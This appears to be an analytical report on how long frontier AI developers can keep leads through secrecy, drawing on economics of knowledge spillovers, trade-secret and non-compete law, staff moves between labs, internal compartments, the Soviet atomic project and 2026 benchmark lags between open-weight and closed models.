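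Publication seems to spread knowledge faster. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* measured this speed by the most common delay before one firm's work cites another's. The delay was 3.3 years for scientific papers and 4.8 years for the same companies' technology, so a firm that publishes its science may help others about a year and a half sooner. But scientific ideas might spread faster than technology for reasons other than publication, and a firm can use an idea long before citing it, or without ever citing it.

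If every firm withholds its advances, each also loses what it would have learned from the others. Levin and colleagues cited the semiconductor industry of the 1950s and 1960s, which they said progressed quickly because firms could build on one another's work. They thought strong protection of each invention might have prevented such rapid progress. A leader that started a general move toward secrecy could therefore slow its own research. Its lead would then depend on whether it had been learning more from its rivals than they had from it.

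In the hoarding model, Kokotajlo assumed that a project loses nothing by keeping its discoveries to itself. But in some industries, firms trade technology directly, and a firm with nothing to offer is left out. Cohen and colleagues found that, among firms that patented products, 80 percent of computer firms and two-thirds of semiconductor firms did so partly to have something to bargain with. Their interviewees described firms that would not sell their technology but would trade it for something equally valuable. Frontier developers could make similar bargains, but a secret is harder to trade than a patent because the other side cannot judge its value without learning some of it.

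### From manufacturing to AI

The spillover studies measure the average benefit of a firm's research to all other firms, which does not determine how long a leader stays ahead. Suppose the leaders of two industries do research that is equally valuable to others. In the first industry, the nearest rival learns everything within three months. In the second, the nearest rival needs three years, but more distant firms learn a great deal. The social return could be the same in both industries, even though the second leader stays ahead twelve times as long. Estimating an AI developer's lead would require knowing what its closest competitors learn and when.

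Patents are also a poor guide to AI research. Lucking and colleagues included only listed companies with at least one patent, which would leave out a young private company such as OpenAI. They used patents to decide which firms were close to each other. Much of what a frontier developer knows, such as how to prepare training data or which experiments failed, may never appear in a patent. If such knowledge leaks, the benefit may still show up in a rival's output, but economists using this method could credit it to the wrong firm or miss it.

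Mansfield's figures for copying are probably more relevant, since they include everything an imitator had to do, whether or not the innovator had patented anything. But a rival copying a factory-made product usually knows what it is trying to match. AI developers improve their models so often that a rival that takes 70 percent as long to copy a model as the leader took to develop it may finish after the leader has replaced it. The rival can then stay a few months behind for years, even though each advance soon leaks.

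The surveys are also much better evidence about firms that hide their methods than about firms that keep a finished product to themselves. Manufacturers normally develop products to sell, and the head start that executives valued so highly came from reaching the market first. A developer that uses its best model only internally can get a head start in research instead, but it will lose the customers, sales experience and revenue that made being first so valuable to these companies.

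## What trade-secret law and staff moves do to secrets

A developer that hides its training methods still has to share them with the researchers who use them, and any of those researchers can resign. Trade-secret law limits what they may take to a rival. Some states and countries also let an employer delay the move, but California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, generally does not.

### What the law forbids

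Trade-secret law forbids people to obtain a secret by improper means, or to disclose or use it when they have a duty to keep it confidential. Improper means can include acts that are otherwise legal. *Trade secrets and innovation* (Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay, 2018) describes a 1970 case in which photographers took pictures from the air of a methanol plant that DuPont was building behind a fence. This was not a crime, but the court ruled that the photographers had wrongfully taken DuPont's trade secrets.

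Trade-secret law leaves rivals free to make the same discovery themselves, whereas a patent would stop them from using it for up to twenty years. Rivals can also take apart a product they have bought to learn how it was made. A customer who distills an AI model may break the seller's terms of use, but that is a separate legal claim from trade-secret theft.

The law also lets employees take their general skills to a new job. Before the Civil War, American courts usually presumed that workers owned their ideas and employers owned only physical things, such as laboratory notebooks and equipment. From the 1890s, courts began to treat some of what employees knew as the employer's property. But in 1911 a New York court said it could not make a man who changed employers "wipe clean the slate of his memory."

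It is hard to separate an AI researcher's skills from a former employer's secrets. Knowing how to rescue a large training run that has gone wrong is mostly skill, while the exact data mixture used to train a particular model is a secret. A researcher who saw a former employer's experiments fail may also have a sense that a promising line of research leads nowhere, which could count as either skill or a secret.

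### Blocking the move itself

Employers usually make staff sign non-disclosure agreements, but *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2008) points out that breaches are hard to detect or prove. Many employers therefore add a non-compete clause, which bars an employee from joining or starting a competing business for a set time after leaving. To enforce the clause, the employer doesn't have to prove that the employee disclosed a secret.

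Many US states enforce non-competes if their length and geographic reach are reasonable, but California has refused to since the nineteenth century. Its statute voids contracts that stop people from practicing a lawful profession, trade or business, and its courts have not let companies avoid this by specifying that another state's law governs the contract. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson proposed that this rule was the original cause of Silicon Valley's job-hopping.

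In some states, a court can block an employee's move to another company even without a non-compete. Under the doctrine of "inevitable disclosure," an employer argues that a former employee could not do the new job without using its secrets, even if the employee intends to keep them. The leading case is *PepsiCo v. Redmond*. In 1994, William Redmond, who managed sports drinks at PepsiCo, accepted a job at Quaker, which made Gatorade. He had no non-compete, and he had agreed with Quaker not to disclose other companies' secrets. A court in Illinois still barred him from the job for about five months because he knew PepsiCo's pricing and marketing plans.

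After 1995, courts in several other states, including Washington and Utah, accepted the doctrine. California and Massachusetts are among the states that rejected it, and the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 leaves states free to do so.

### Does stronger protection produce more research?

The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Trade Secrets in Innovation Policy* (2010) describes arguments for and against protecting trade secrets. Firms have more reason to invent if they can keep the benefits, but secrecy keeps inventions from others who could build on them, and it may stop skilled people from changing employers.

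From 1981 onward, states adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law that defined trade secrets and set remedies for their theft. They did so at different times, so economists can compare firms that had gained stronger protection with firms that had not yet. Png (2017), in *Law and Innovation*, built an index of each state's legal protection for trade secrets and compared it with companies' research spending from 1979 to 1998. The act was associated with 3.2 percent more research spending at the average pharmaceutical company and 3.1 percent more at the average maker of computers and office equipment. It had no significant association with research spending in soaps and cleaners or in industrial machinery. Larger companies and high-tech industries accounted for the increase.

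Contigiani and colleagues used a similar method to study inevitable disclosure and found that inventors produced less after a court accepted the doctrine. They followed the patents of 353,889 American inventors from 1976 to 2003 and compared each inventor's record before and after the change with the records of inventors in states where the law had not changed. They weighted each patent by how often later patents cited it, to account for quality. Measured this way, inventors' output was 4 to 6 percent lower two to four years after the change. In Illinois, the drop was about 7 percent compared with seven other Midwestern states.

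A fall in patents could simply mean that firms were keeping more inventions secret. Png's companion paper, *Secrecy and Patents*, finds that the Uniform Trade Secrets Act was associated with 38.6 percent fewer patents after one year. To address this concern, Contigiani and colleagues looked separately at industries whose products have few components, such as chemicals. A firm with only one patent on a product gives up a lot by switching to secrecy, so it is less likely to switch. Citations per patent fell by about 5 percent in these industries but did not fall in industries such as electronics, whose products combine many patented parts.

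The drop seems to come from weaker motivation, though the evidence for this is indirect. If inventors had suffered from meeting fewer new ideas, their patents should have combined technologies in less unusual ways, and this did not happen. But inventors in the simpler industries began producing work useful across a wider range of fields. Contigiani and colleagues suggest that these inventors could no longer use good work to win a better job at a direct competitor, or a raise from an employer that feared losing them, so they had less reason to excel in their own specialty and more reason to impress employers outside it.

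These results can be reconciled because the Uniform Trade Secrets Act mainly made theft riskier, while the inevitable disclosure doctrine stopped honest people from changing jobs. A developer may therefore benefit from laws that punish copying but lose from laws that keep its staff from leaving. An AI model depends on many methods used together, so it resembles electronics more than chemicals, and the loss could be smaller than 4 to 6 percent. But AI researchers get unusually large outside offers, so they may care more than most inventors about being free to accept one.

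### What happens when leaving gets harder

Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer (2006) tested Gilson's idea with monthly employment data from the 20 largest metropolitan areas. They found that computer workers in Silicon Valley changed employers about 40 percent more often than average. Workers in California's other computer clusters moved about as often as those in Silicon Valley, which suggests that state law plays a role. But outside the computer industry, Californians moved no more than other Americans. Marx and colleagues note that Fallick and his co-authors warned that they could not rule out other causes, such as local culture.

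Michigan accidentally provided a better test. It had banned non-competes since 1905, but its legislature repealed the ban in March 1985 as part of a general reform of antitrust law. More than twenty pages of legislative analysis did not mention non-competes, and two Michigan labor lawyers recalled that the change surprised everyone. Employers could suddenly enforce non-competes, for reasons unrelated to how often their inventors were changing jobs.

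Marx and colleagues tracked 98,468 inventors who had patented before the change, either in Michigan or in another state that did not enforce non-competes. They counted a job move whenever an inventor's next patent belonged to a different employer. After the change, Michigan inventors outside the car industry were 19.8 percent less likely to move than if the state had followed the other states' trend. Job moves still increased in Michigan, but more slowly than in the other states.

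The effect was larger for specialists. An inventor whose patents were one standard deviation more concentrated in one field than average was a further 12.4 percent less likely to move. Unlike a generalist, a specialist often can't move to a firm that doesn't compete with the old one. People who train frontier AI models are extreme specialists, and nearly every employer that could make full use of their skills competes with their current one.

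Some people left their specialty instead. *Regional Technological Dynamism and Noncompete Clauses* (2016) finds that Michigan's technical workers became more likely to switch industries, that those who switched earned less, and that fewer people in the state moved into new types of jobs. Other inventors left for states that did not enforce non-competes, and they tended to be those whose work had the most impact.

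One of the lawyers told Marx and colleagues that Michigan employers liked having a "hiring shield" but came to realize they had lost a "hiring sword." Losing the ability to hire from rivals is also the main difficulty for a developer that wants stricter rules for its whole industry. A clear leader would probably still gain, because its staff know more that would help rivals than rivals' staff know that would help it. A developer that is ahead in some areas and behind in others might lose more from being unable to hire rivals' staff than it gained from keeping its own.

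### Learning from people who leave

A company that loses a researcher can also learn from the move. Corredoira and Rosenkopf (2010), in *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot?*, studied 154 semiconductor firms and 450 moves between them from 1980 to 1994. They tested whether a firm that lost an inventor later cited the new employer's patents more often. They controlled for alliances between the two firms, the similarity of their technology, and hiring in the other direction.

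When an inventor moved to a firm in a different region, the old employer cited the new one about 25 percent more. Former colleagues may have stayed in touch with the inventor, or they may have started paying attention to the inventor's new company. When both firms were in the same region, the move had no significant effect. Firms in the same region already cited each other over 50 percent more than distant firms did, so one more personal connection probably added little.

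The overall pattern is plausible, but the contrast between near and distant moves was less clear when Corredoira and Rosenkopf compared each pair of firms only with itself over time. Patent citations also miss most of what colleagues tell each other informally.

The return flow offsets only a little of what a secretive developer loses when staff leave. OpenAI and Anthropic are both in San Francisco, so a researcher who moves between them would open few new channels, while one who leaves for London or Beijing could open more. The channels also work best when people on both sides are free to talk. If a developer forbids its staff to discuss their work with friends elsewhere, those friends may stop discussing theirs.

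### Staff moves between AI developers

AI researchers change employers often enough for this to matter. The venture capital firm SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2025) estimated that 80 percent of Anthropic's employees were still there two years after joining, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. If employees left at a constant rate, about 11 percent of Anthropic's staff and 18 percent of OpenAI's left each year.

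SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse, and for DeepMind the ratio was nearly eleven to one. If people carry knowledge with them, Anthropic gained far more of it than it lost. That may have helped it catch up, though talented people also tend to join a company that is already doing well.

Meta then spent heavily to try to reach the frontier. In June 2025 it invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new superintelligence group. Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Over the summer Meta hired researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, including Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT. A few recruits left within weeks.

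Offers like this can make commercial sense. Anthropic's computing bill in the third quarter of 2026 was about $108 million a day, so for a company of that size, a recruit who prevents one day of wasted computing is worth a $100 million bonus. A developer that relies on loyalty or ordinary salaries to protect its methods is therefore at risk whenever a richer rival falls behind.

Under California law, the companies Meta recruited from could do little to stop their staff from leaving. Google DeepMind has more power over its employees in London, because English courts enforce reasonable non-competes. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that some of DeepMind's staff in Britain had non-competes of up to a year, during which Google kept paying them. Google can therefore delay moves to rivals in Britain while hiring from OpenAI and Anthropic in California without waiting. This costs Google up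 to a year's pay for each idle researcher, and the clause probably deters some recruits.

If DeepMind is six months ahead of a rival when a researcher resigns, and the researcher must wait a year before joining that rival, the rival will probably have found most of the researcher's specific ideas, or better ones, by then. The researcher's judgment about what to try next will stay useful for longer.

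### What the lawsuits can reach

The main court cases suggest that trade-secret law works better against people who copy files than against companies that hire a rival's staff. The clearest example is the conviction of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors could show the jury what he had copied and when.

In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, accusing him of copying confidential files before he left. A federal judge in California temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. Under California law, xAI could not have blocked the move merely because of what Li knew, but the court could act on the accusation that he had copied files.

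The next month xAI sued OpenAI itself, alleging that OpenAI was hiring xAI's staff to get xAI's secrets. The judge dismissed the complaint in February 2026 but allowed xAI to file a new one. She found that xAI had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI had encouraged anyone to steal, or that the former employees had used stolen secrets at OpenAI. Companies will often struggle to meet this standard, because the evidence of use is inside the rival's own secret research.

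Even a successful lawsuit may come too late to protect a lead. Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, sued Uber in February 2017 over files that a former engineer had taken. Uber settled a year later for shares worth about $245 million. A payment like that can make up for lost profits, but it doesn't restore lost time, and a foreign rival might never pay. If frontier developers are only a few months apart, a year-long case will probably outlast the advantage it concerns.

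### What a researcher can carry

A researcher who leaves without copying anything takes ideas, judgment, and memories of what worked and what failed. The model weights, the training data, the company's code and the computing power stay behind. The new employer has to rebuild what is missing before it can use the ideas.

What the researcher remembers can still save a rival a lot of time. Suppose there are ten plausible ways to improve a model, each takes a month to test, and only one works. A rival that tests them one at a time in random order needs 5.5 months on average. A recruit who remembers the answer reduces this to one month. Ruling out the nine failures was most of the work of the discovery, and a company would find it hardest to prove that anyone had taken its knowledge of them.

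The recruit saves the rival less time if the rival can test several ideas at once. A rival with enough computing power to try all ten together finds the answer in a month anyway, so the recruit only saves it money. Departures therefore help a rival most when it has the skill to use an idea but too little computing power to search for it.

Some methods also depend on knowledge spread across a team. One person may know how to prepare the data and another how to keep thousands of chips running together, and neither could reproduce the model alone. Rivals therefore have a reason to recruit groups, as Meta did. A developer might protect itself by making sure that few people know enough to be worth $100 million to a rival.

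### Compartments inside a lab

AI companies already use compartments, rules that limit a piece of information to the people who need it. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that while OpenAI was developing o1, staff could discuss the project in shared offices only with colleagues cleared to know about it.

Compartments reduce leaks by limiting how many people could take a secret to a rival. Suppose each person has a 2 percent chance per year of joining a close rival, which would be about right for Anthropic if a fifth of the people who leave join one. If *n* people know a secret and decide independently, the chance that none of them has joined a close rival after *t* years is about e^(−0.02*nt*).

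| People who know the secret | Chance that one joins a rival within a year | Median time until the first one does |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18 percent | 3.5 years |
| 30 | 45 percent | 14 months |
| 100 | 86 percent | 4 months |
| 300 | Over 99 percent | 6 weeks |

At OpenAI's rate of departures, the times would be a little over half as long. They would also be shorter if rivals can tell who knows the most valuable secrets and make them the best offers. But not everyone who changes jobs reveals what they know, which would make the times longer. A one-year non-compete would add twelve months to every time in the last column, a much larger proportional increase when 300 people know a secret than when ten do.

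On these figures, limiting knowledge of a breakthrough to the few dozen people Aschenbrenner had in mind would keep it from rivals for about a year, longer than most current leads.

But compartments also slow research down. People repeat experiments that another team has already tried, or miss a combination of two ideas because nobody knows both. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled supervising young technicians at Los Alamos during the Manhattan Project who did calculations without knowing what they were for. They solved three problems in nine months. After he got permission to tell them about the bomb, they invented better methods, worked nights, and solved nine problems in three months. Better organization explains part of the speedup, and AI researchers know more about their work than those technicians did. Still, scientists at Los Alamos talked to one another more freely than the army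 wanted, and the project's leaders thought the speed was worth the risk. One of those scientists, Klaus Fuchs, passed the bomb's design to the Soviet Union.

Compartments may also hurt motivation. If Contigiani and colleagues are right, people work harder when outsiders can see their ability. Researchers who can neither publish nor describe their work to colleagues down the hall would have trouble showing anyone how good they are. They may want more pay, or leave for a company where they can talk about their work.

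A rough calculation helps show when compartments are worth their drawbacks. Suppose an equally capable rival would make each of the developer's discoveries independently after six months, but learns a discovery sooner if someone who knows it joins the rival. A secret known to 300 people then lasts 1.9 months on average, while one known to 30 lasts 5.2 months. Compartments that reduce the number from 300 to 30 therefore extend the developer's lead by as much as 3.3 months.

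Suppose that compartments also slow the developer's research by 10 percent, the slowdown Aschenbrenner was willing to accept for security. The developer then loses 1.2 months of progress each year to a rival that works at full speed. The extra 3.3 months is a one-time gain, but the loss accumulates. After a little under three years, the developer would have been better off without compartments. If they slow research by 30 percent, the gain lasts only about eleven months.

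## Whether rivals can use what they learn

A researcher who changes employers can tell the new one what worked, but the new employer still has to understand the idea and build it into its own models. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued in 1989 and 1990 that a firm acquires this ability largely by doing its own research. Research produces new knowledge and makes the people who do it better at using other people's knowledge. *Absorptive Capacity* cites an experiment in which students learned the programming language LISP much more effectively if they already knew another language, Pascal.

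### Research as a way of learning

Aghion and Jaravel (2015), in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, reprint Cohen and Levinthal's 1989 model. The usable knowledge that a firm gains is

*z* = *M* + *γ*(*θS* + *T*),

where *M* is the firm's own research, *S* is the research of all its rivals, *θ* is the share of that research that leaks out, and *T* is knowledge from outside the industry, such as university research. The firm can use only a fraction *γ* of what is available. That fraction rises with the firm's own research, though each extra unit of research raises it by less than the one before.

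A developer that withholds its advances lowers *θ*. Suppose a leader does 50 units of research a month and half of it leaks. A close rival that can use half of what leaks gains 12.5 units a month from the leader, while a distant rival that can use a tenth gains 2.5. If the leader stops every leak, the close rival loses five times as much as the distant one.

Cohen and Levinthal expected a firm's own research to matter most when outside knowledge is complex, advances quickly, builds on earlier findings or is hard to write down. They could not observe how much firms absorbed, so they used data on 1,719 business units at 318 American firms to test whether firms did more research when outside knowledge was harder to learn. They assumed that firms find basic science harder to use than applied science, which is closer to their needs. When managers rated a basic science such as physics one point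 more relevant on a seven-point scale, research spending was about 0.19 percent of sales higher. For an applied science, it was 0.08 percent of sales lower. Among the applied fields, only computer science had an effect like that of a basic science, perhaps because it was advancing so fast.

This evidence is indirect, since industries that depend on basic science may do more research for other reasons. Leahy and Neary (2007), in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, object to the model's assumption that the fraction a firm absorbs does not depend on how much there is to absorb. A team that can keep up with half of 100 papers a month probably cannot keep up with half of 1,000. In their more general model, the effort of absorbing makes a firm's own research more valuable to it and its rivals' research less valuable.

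It is also unclear what makes a firm good at absorbing knowledge. More than 10,000 published works cited the idea over the next twenty years, but according to *Microfoundations of Internal and External Absorptive Capacity Routines*, the routines involved "remain a black box", with very few exceptions. This makes it hard to estimate *γ* for an AI company.

### How laggards catch up

During the Second World War, Britain gave the United States its plans for the jet engine. The Americans had a large aircraft industry and Britain's full cooperation, but they still needed ten months to redraw the plans to suit American practice.

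Griffith, Redding and Van Reenen (2000), in *Mapping the Two Faces of R&D*, use this example to introduce a study of 13 manufacturing industries in 12 rich countries from 1970 to 1992. For each industry, they treated the country with the highest productivity as the frontier and tested whether research helped the others catch up. In simplified form, they estimated

productivity growth = *ρR* + *δ*₁*D* + *δ*₂*RD* + other influences,

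where *R* is research spending as a share of output and *D* is the logarithm of the frontier's productivity divided by the industry's own. The first term measures research as a source of new ideas. The third measures research as a way of learning from the leader, which should matter more to an industry that is further behind. By this formula, the learning benefit is about three times as large for an industry half as productive as the frontier as for one that is 80 percent as productive.

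Griffith and her co-authors found that research helped in both ways, and the 2004 journal version of *Mapping the two faces of R&D* reached the same conclusion. But other economists got different results from similar data. In *Frontier Technology, Absorptive Capacity and Distance*, Kneller (2002) found that research raised productivity but did not help technology spread between countries. In *Absorptive Capacity and Frontier Technology*, Kneller and Stevens (2003) found that countries with a more skilled workforce used frontier technology more efficiently, but their evidence for an effect of research was less robust. The evidence that skilled people help a laggard catch up is therefore stronger than the evidence that research spending does. All three studies compare national industries, so they provide little evidence about how quickly one company can copy another.

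A rival far behind the leader has more to learn than a close follower, but it may be less able to learn it. Aghion and Jaravel describe economic models in which a country far behind the frontier makes a bigger jump each time it adopts a new technology. In other models, such a country lacks the skilled workers or credit it needs to adopt the technology, and falls further behind.

In *What Happened to U.S. Business Dynamism?* (2023), Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates argued that American firms have become slower to learn from their industries' leaders. Since about 1980, industries have become more concentrated, profits have risen, and people have started fewer new businesses. Akcigit and Ates modeled industries in which a follower catches up either by inventing something itself or by learning what the leader knows. Slower learning from leaders fitted the trends better than the other possible causes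 they compared, including changes in taxes, research subsidies and the cost of entering a market. In their model, slower learning also discourages followers from trying to catch up, which further protects the leader.

If they are right, secrecy may protect a leader better today than Mansfield's surveys from the 1980s suggest. However, they did not observe the slowdown but inferred it from its supposed effects. Large firms might instead have pulled ahead because software and data are worth more to a bigger business. In that case, their rivals would know what to do but couldn't afford to do it. Lucking and colleagues also found that spillovers had been broadly stable for thirty years, though that average could hide a decline in what followers learn from leaders.

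### Knowing and being able

A rival may know that something is possible without knowing how to do it, and it may know how without having the means.

| What the rival gets | How it might get it | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that an approach works | The leader announces a result, as OpenAI did with o1 | The method, and the means to use it |
| Knowledge of the method | A former employee explains it | Code, data, skilled staff and computing power |
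| The finished model | A thief copies the weights | Enough chips to run it |

A developer close to the frontier may gain a lot from the announcement alone. Its researchers have probably already considered the approach, and they have the code and chips to test it within days or weeks. A company that has never trained a large model might gain little even from a full description. It would not know which details mattered, and none of its staff would have seen a large training run fail and fixed it.

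In *The role of firm capabilities and industry in the knowledge spillover*, Audretsch and colleagues found a similar difference between near and distant knowledge. Firms could benefit from others in their own industry and region even if they did very little research, but they needed substantial capabilities to use ideas from other industries. So a small AI company in San Francisco may be able to learn from nearby AI companies even if it spends little on research.

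A distant company can try to hire the ability it lacks. *Absorptive Capacity* warns that this takes time, because new technical staff have to learn how their employer works, and much of that is not written down. They also need colleagues who can understand them, so a few star researchers are less useful to a company without an experienced team.

Knowledge helps a rival most when it is the only thing the rival is missing. Suppose two companies would each need six months to work out the leader's method, or one month if somebody explained it. The first company already has enough chips, so an explanation saves it five months. The second needs 18 months to obtain chips and can work out the method while it waits. It finishes after 18 months with or without an explanation, so the leader gains nothing by keeping the method from it.

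### The Soviet bomb

After the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, everyone knew an atomic bomb was possible. Five days later, the US government published the Smyth Report, an official account of the Manhattan Project. It left out important details, but Soviet engineers could use it as a checklist of problems to solve.

Spies supplied many of the missing details. They passed the Soviet Union about 10,000 pages of technical material, including methods of separating uranium isotopes and plans of the plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Two spies separately supplied the design of the plutonium bomb. Another handed over a sample of uranium-235 weighing only 162 micrograms.

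The Soviet Union still had to find uranium ore, build reactors to turn uranium into plutonium, and build chemical plants to extract the plutonium. Making the nuclear material had also taken up most of the Manhattan Project's effort. The Soviets tested their first bomb, a copy of the American plutonium design, on August 29, 1949, just over four years after the first American test.

The historian David Holloway estimated that the Soviet Union would have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage, which means the spies saved two or three years out of six or seven. Another historian, Michael Gordin, doubts that they saved much time, because Soviet scientists checked the stolen data so laboriously. The project's leaders had reason to believe they would be executed if the first test failed, so they needed to be sure that the design was not American disinformation. Gordin does accept that the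 stolen material removed a lot of uncertainty. Holloway's estimate is a judgment rather than a calculation, but it seems more plausible, since checking a design is usually easier than inventing one.

The Soviet Union could use what it stole because it already had strong schools of physics and radiochemistry. By 1941, its researchers had made considerable progress on the conditions for an explosive chain reaction. A country without such scientists might have been no closer to a bomb after receiving the same 10,000 pages.

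The stolen design also helped the Soviets with their shortage of materials. The United States and its allies had tried to corner the world's supply of high-quality uranium ore. The simplest type of bomb fires one piece of uranium-235 into another, but separating enough uranium-235 from the poor ore the Soviets had would have been slow and expensive. The plutonium bomb is harder to design, but poor ore was good enough for making plutonium. By failing to keep the design secret, the Americans weakened their attempt to control uranium ore.

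A stolen AI method could have the same effect. An ordinary trick may not help a rival that is waiting for chips, but a method that halves the computing power needed for training would let it start with half as many. This is why Aschenbrenner measured algorithmic secrets in computing power. A leader that relies on a rival's shortage of chips therefore has most reason to hide the methods that save computing power.

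### Where the comparison with AI fails

A thief can use stolen weights almost immediately, unlike a stolen bomb design. Suppose a model has two trillion weights, each taking up one byte. Sixteen chips with 180 gigabytes of memory each could hold it, with room left for the calculations. A thief with those chips and suitable software could have the model running within days.

Anyone who stole the model's weights would still need many thousands of chips to serve a large market or to run enough copies of it to do research on a large scale. The weights also do not include the method that produced them. But the thief could train the model further, remove its guardrails, and distill it using the full output probabilities, which customers do not see. The leader might not learn of the theft until a similar model appeared.

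Stolen methods are also easier to test in AI than in nuclear weapons. The Soviets had to build an industry before they could find out whether their bomb worked, while a rival AI developer can first try a stolen training method on a small model. Some methods that help a small model do not help a large one, so the rival may still have to risk an expensive training run to find out.

The equipment needed is also more widely available now. Nobody had a spare plutonium plant in 1945, but today's frontier developers all have many chips they can switch between projects. The four-year Soviet delay is therefore a poor guide to how long a close rival would need, though it is a better guide for a developer that has to build its own data centers or, like some in China, cannot freely buy the best chips.

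AI models may also make it easier to use other people's research. A good coding model can turn a published description into working code, which helps most at a company with few experts. By selling such a model, the leader may help distant rivals use what everyone else has learned, even if they never distill the model.

### What a secretive developer stops learning

Secrecy can also make the leader worse at absorbing outside knowledge. Cohen and Levinthal warned that a group whose members share a very specialized language may communicate well internally but stop taking in outside ideas. They cite a study in which project teams communicated less with outsiders the longer their members had worked together. In the extreme case, a company rejects good ideas because it did not invent them.

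A secretive AI developer faces some of the same risks. Its staff can read every published paper, but they may have fewer conversations with outsiders about which results to believe. Its internal methods may also become so different from public ones that outside improvements no longer work with them. Cohen and Levinthal thought that a firm in a fast-changing field should expose many of its staff to outside ideas rather than rely on a few people to bring them in, as a developer does when it lets only a few trusted employees talk to outsiders.

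Openness also encourages outsiders to do work that the leader can use. Aghion and Jaravel describe agreements that made it cheaper for scientists to get information about genetically engineered mice, which the company DuPont had controlled. Scientists then did more follow-on research, and it was more varied. When an AI developer publishes a method, outsiders may similarly find improvements that its own staff would have missed. The developer can easily adopt these improvements because they build on its own work.

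Cohen and Levinthal's model illustrates how much this could matter. Suppose the leader does 50 units of research a month and its rival does 40. Half of each company's research leaks to the other, another 200 units are available from outside the industry, and each company can use half of what it receives from these two sources. The leader then gains 160 units of usable knowledge a month and the rival 152.5. If the leader stops all its leaks, the rival's gain falls to 140, and the leader's monthly advantage grows from 7.5 units to 20.

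But if secrecy also reduces the share of outside knowledge the leader can use, from 50 percent to about 44 percent, the leader's advantage falls back to 7.5 units, the same as without secrecy. At 40 percent, the leader learns less each month than the rival.

No study has measured whether secrecy has this effect on AI developers. A leader's own large research program should help it keep understanding others' work, so it probably wouldn't lose touch quickly. The danger also depends on how much useful research outsiders still publish. If the outside supply in the example were 40 units instead of 200, the fraction the leader can use would have to fall from 50 percent to about 29 percent to cancel the benefit of secrecy. As more developers stop publishing, each of them would lose less by falling out of touch.

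## How long AI leads have lasted and what they rested on

In early December 2026, the best downloadable AI model was about three months behind the best commercial one. Manufacturers had much longer leads in the 1980s, when executives most often estimated that a rival would need one to three years to copy a major product.

### How far behind the followers are

The three-month figure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which uses an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. For each open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download, Raschka found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. The model's lag is the time from that day to the release of its weights.

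| Open-weight model | Developer | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 days |

Lags grow between releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4 and 93 days behind by December 3.

Most other estimates are longer. In October, Z.AI's GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (157 in March) and GPT-5.5 (162 in April). Barry therefore puts the lag at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mozilla estimated that Chinese open-weight models were four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

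It is also unclear whether the lag is shrinking. In *Prediction*, Dborin (June 2026) drew a trend line through one Artificial Analysis index and found that the lag would reach zero on December 3. He doubted this because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed just under five months. He was right, since on December 3 Raschka found a lag of 93 days on a related index.

These lags measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. They equal the time lead only if the follower takes as long as the leader did to get from that level to the leader's current one.

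Still, it is safer to measure a lead in days than in points. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, prove that on any measure with a maximum score, a model with a fixed budget eventually catches up with one whose budget keeps growing, because both approach the maximum. Suppose the leader's accuracy on a test rises from 90 to 99 percent while the follower's rises from 80 to 98 percent. The gap falls from ten points to one, but the follower still makes twice as many mistakes. A lag in days avoids this problem because rescaling the scores would not change when the leader first reached a given level, though the lag does depend on which skills the test covers.

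### First place in 2026

The leading American companies are closer together. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's running thread begun in 2024, describes how the lead moved between them on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, and the company then led for a while. Anthropic's rate roughly doubled in late 2025, and the company then caught up and took the lead.

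On Raschka's index, Anthropic's Fable 5 set a record in June 2026 and Fable 5.1 set another at the start of September. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first on Epoch's index in October, with 169 points each. By December 3, Anthropic's new Fable 5.2 was first on Raschka's index. Anthropic therefore seems to have led, shared the lead and led again within six months, though part of this movement may only reflect the different tests the two indices use.

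Google was close behind in October, and when companies are this close, one good release can change the order. Its Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, the same as Fable 5.1, and came out about six weeks later. Gemini 3.8 Flash, released in early September, had scored only 157.

### From o1 to R1, and Kimi K3

OpenAI's o1 is the clearest case of a lead that rested on a secret method. OpenAI announced it on September 12, 2024, and 130 days later DeepSeek released R1. R1's lag on Raschka's index is also 130 days.

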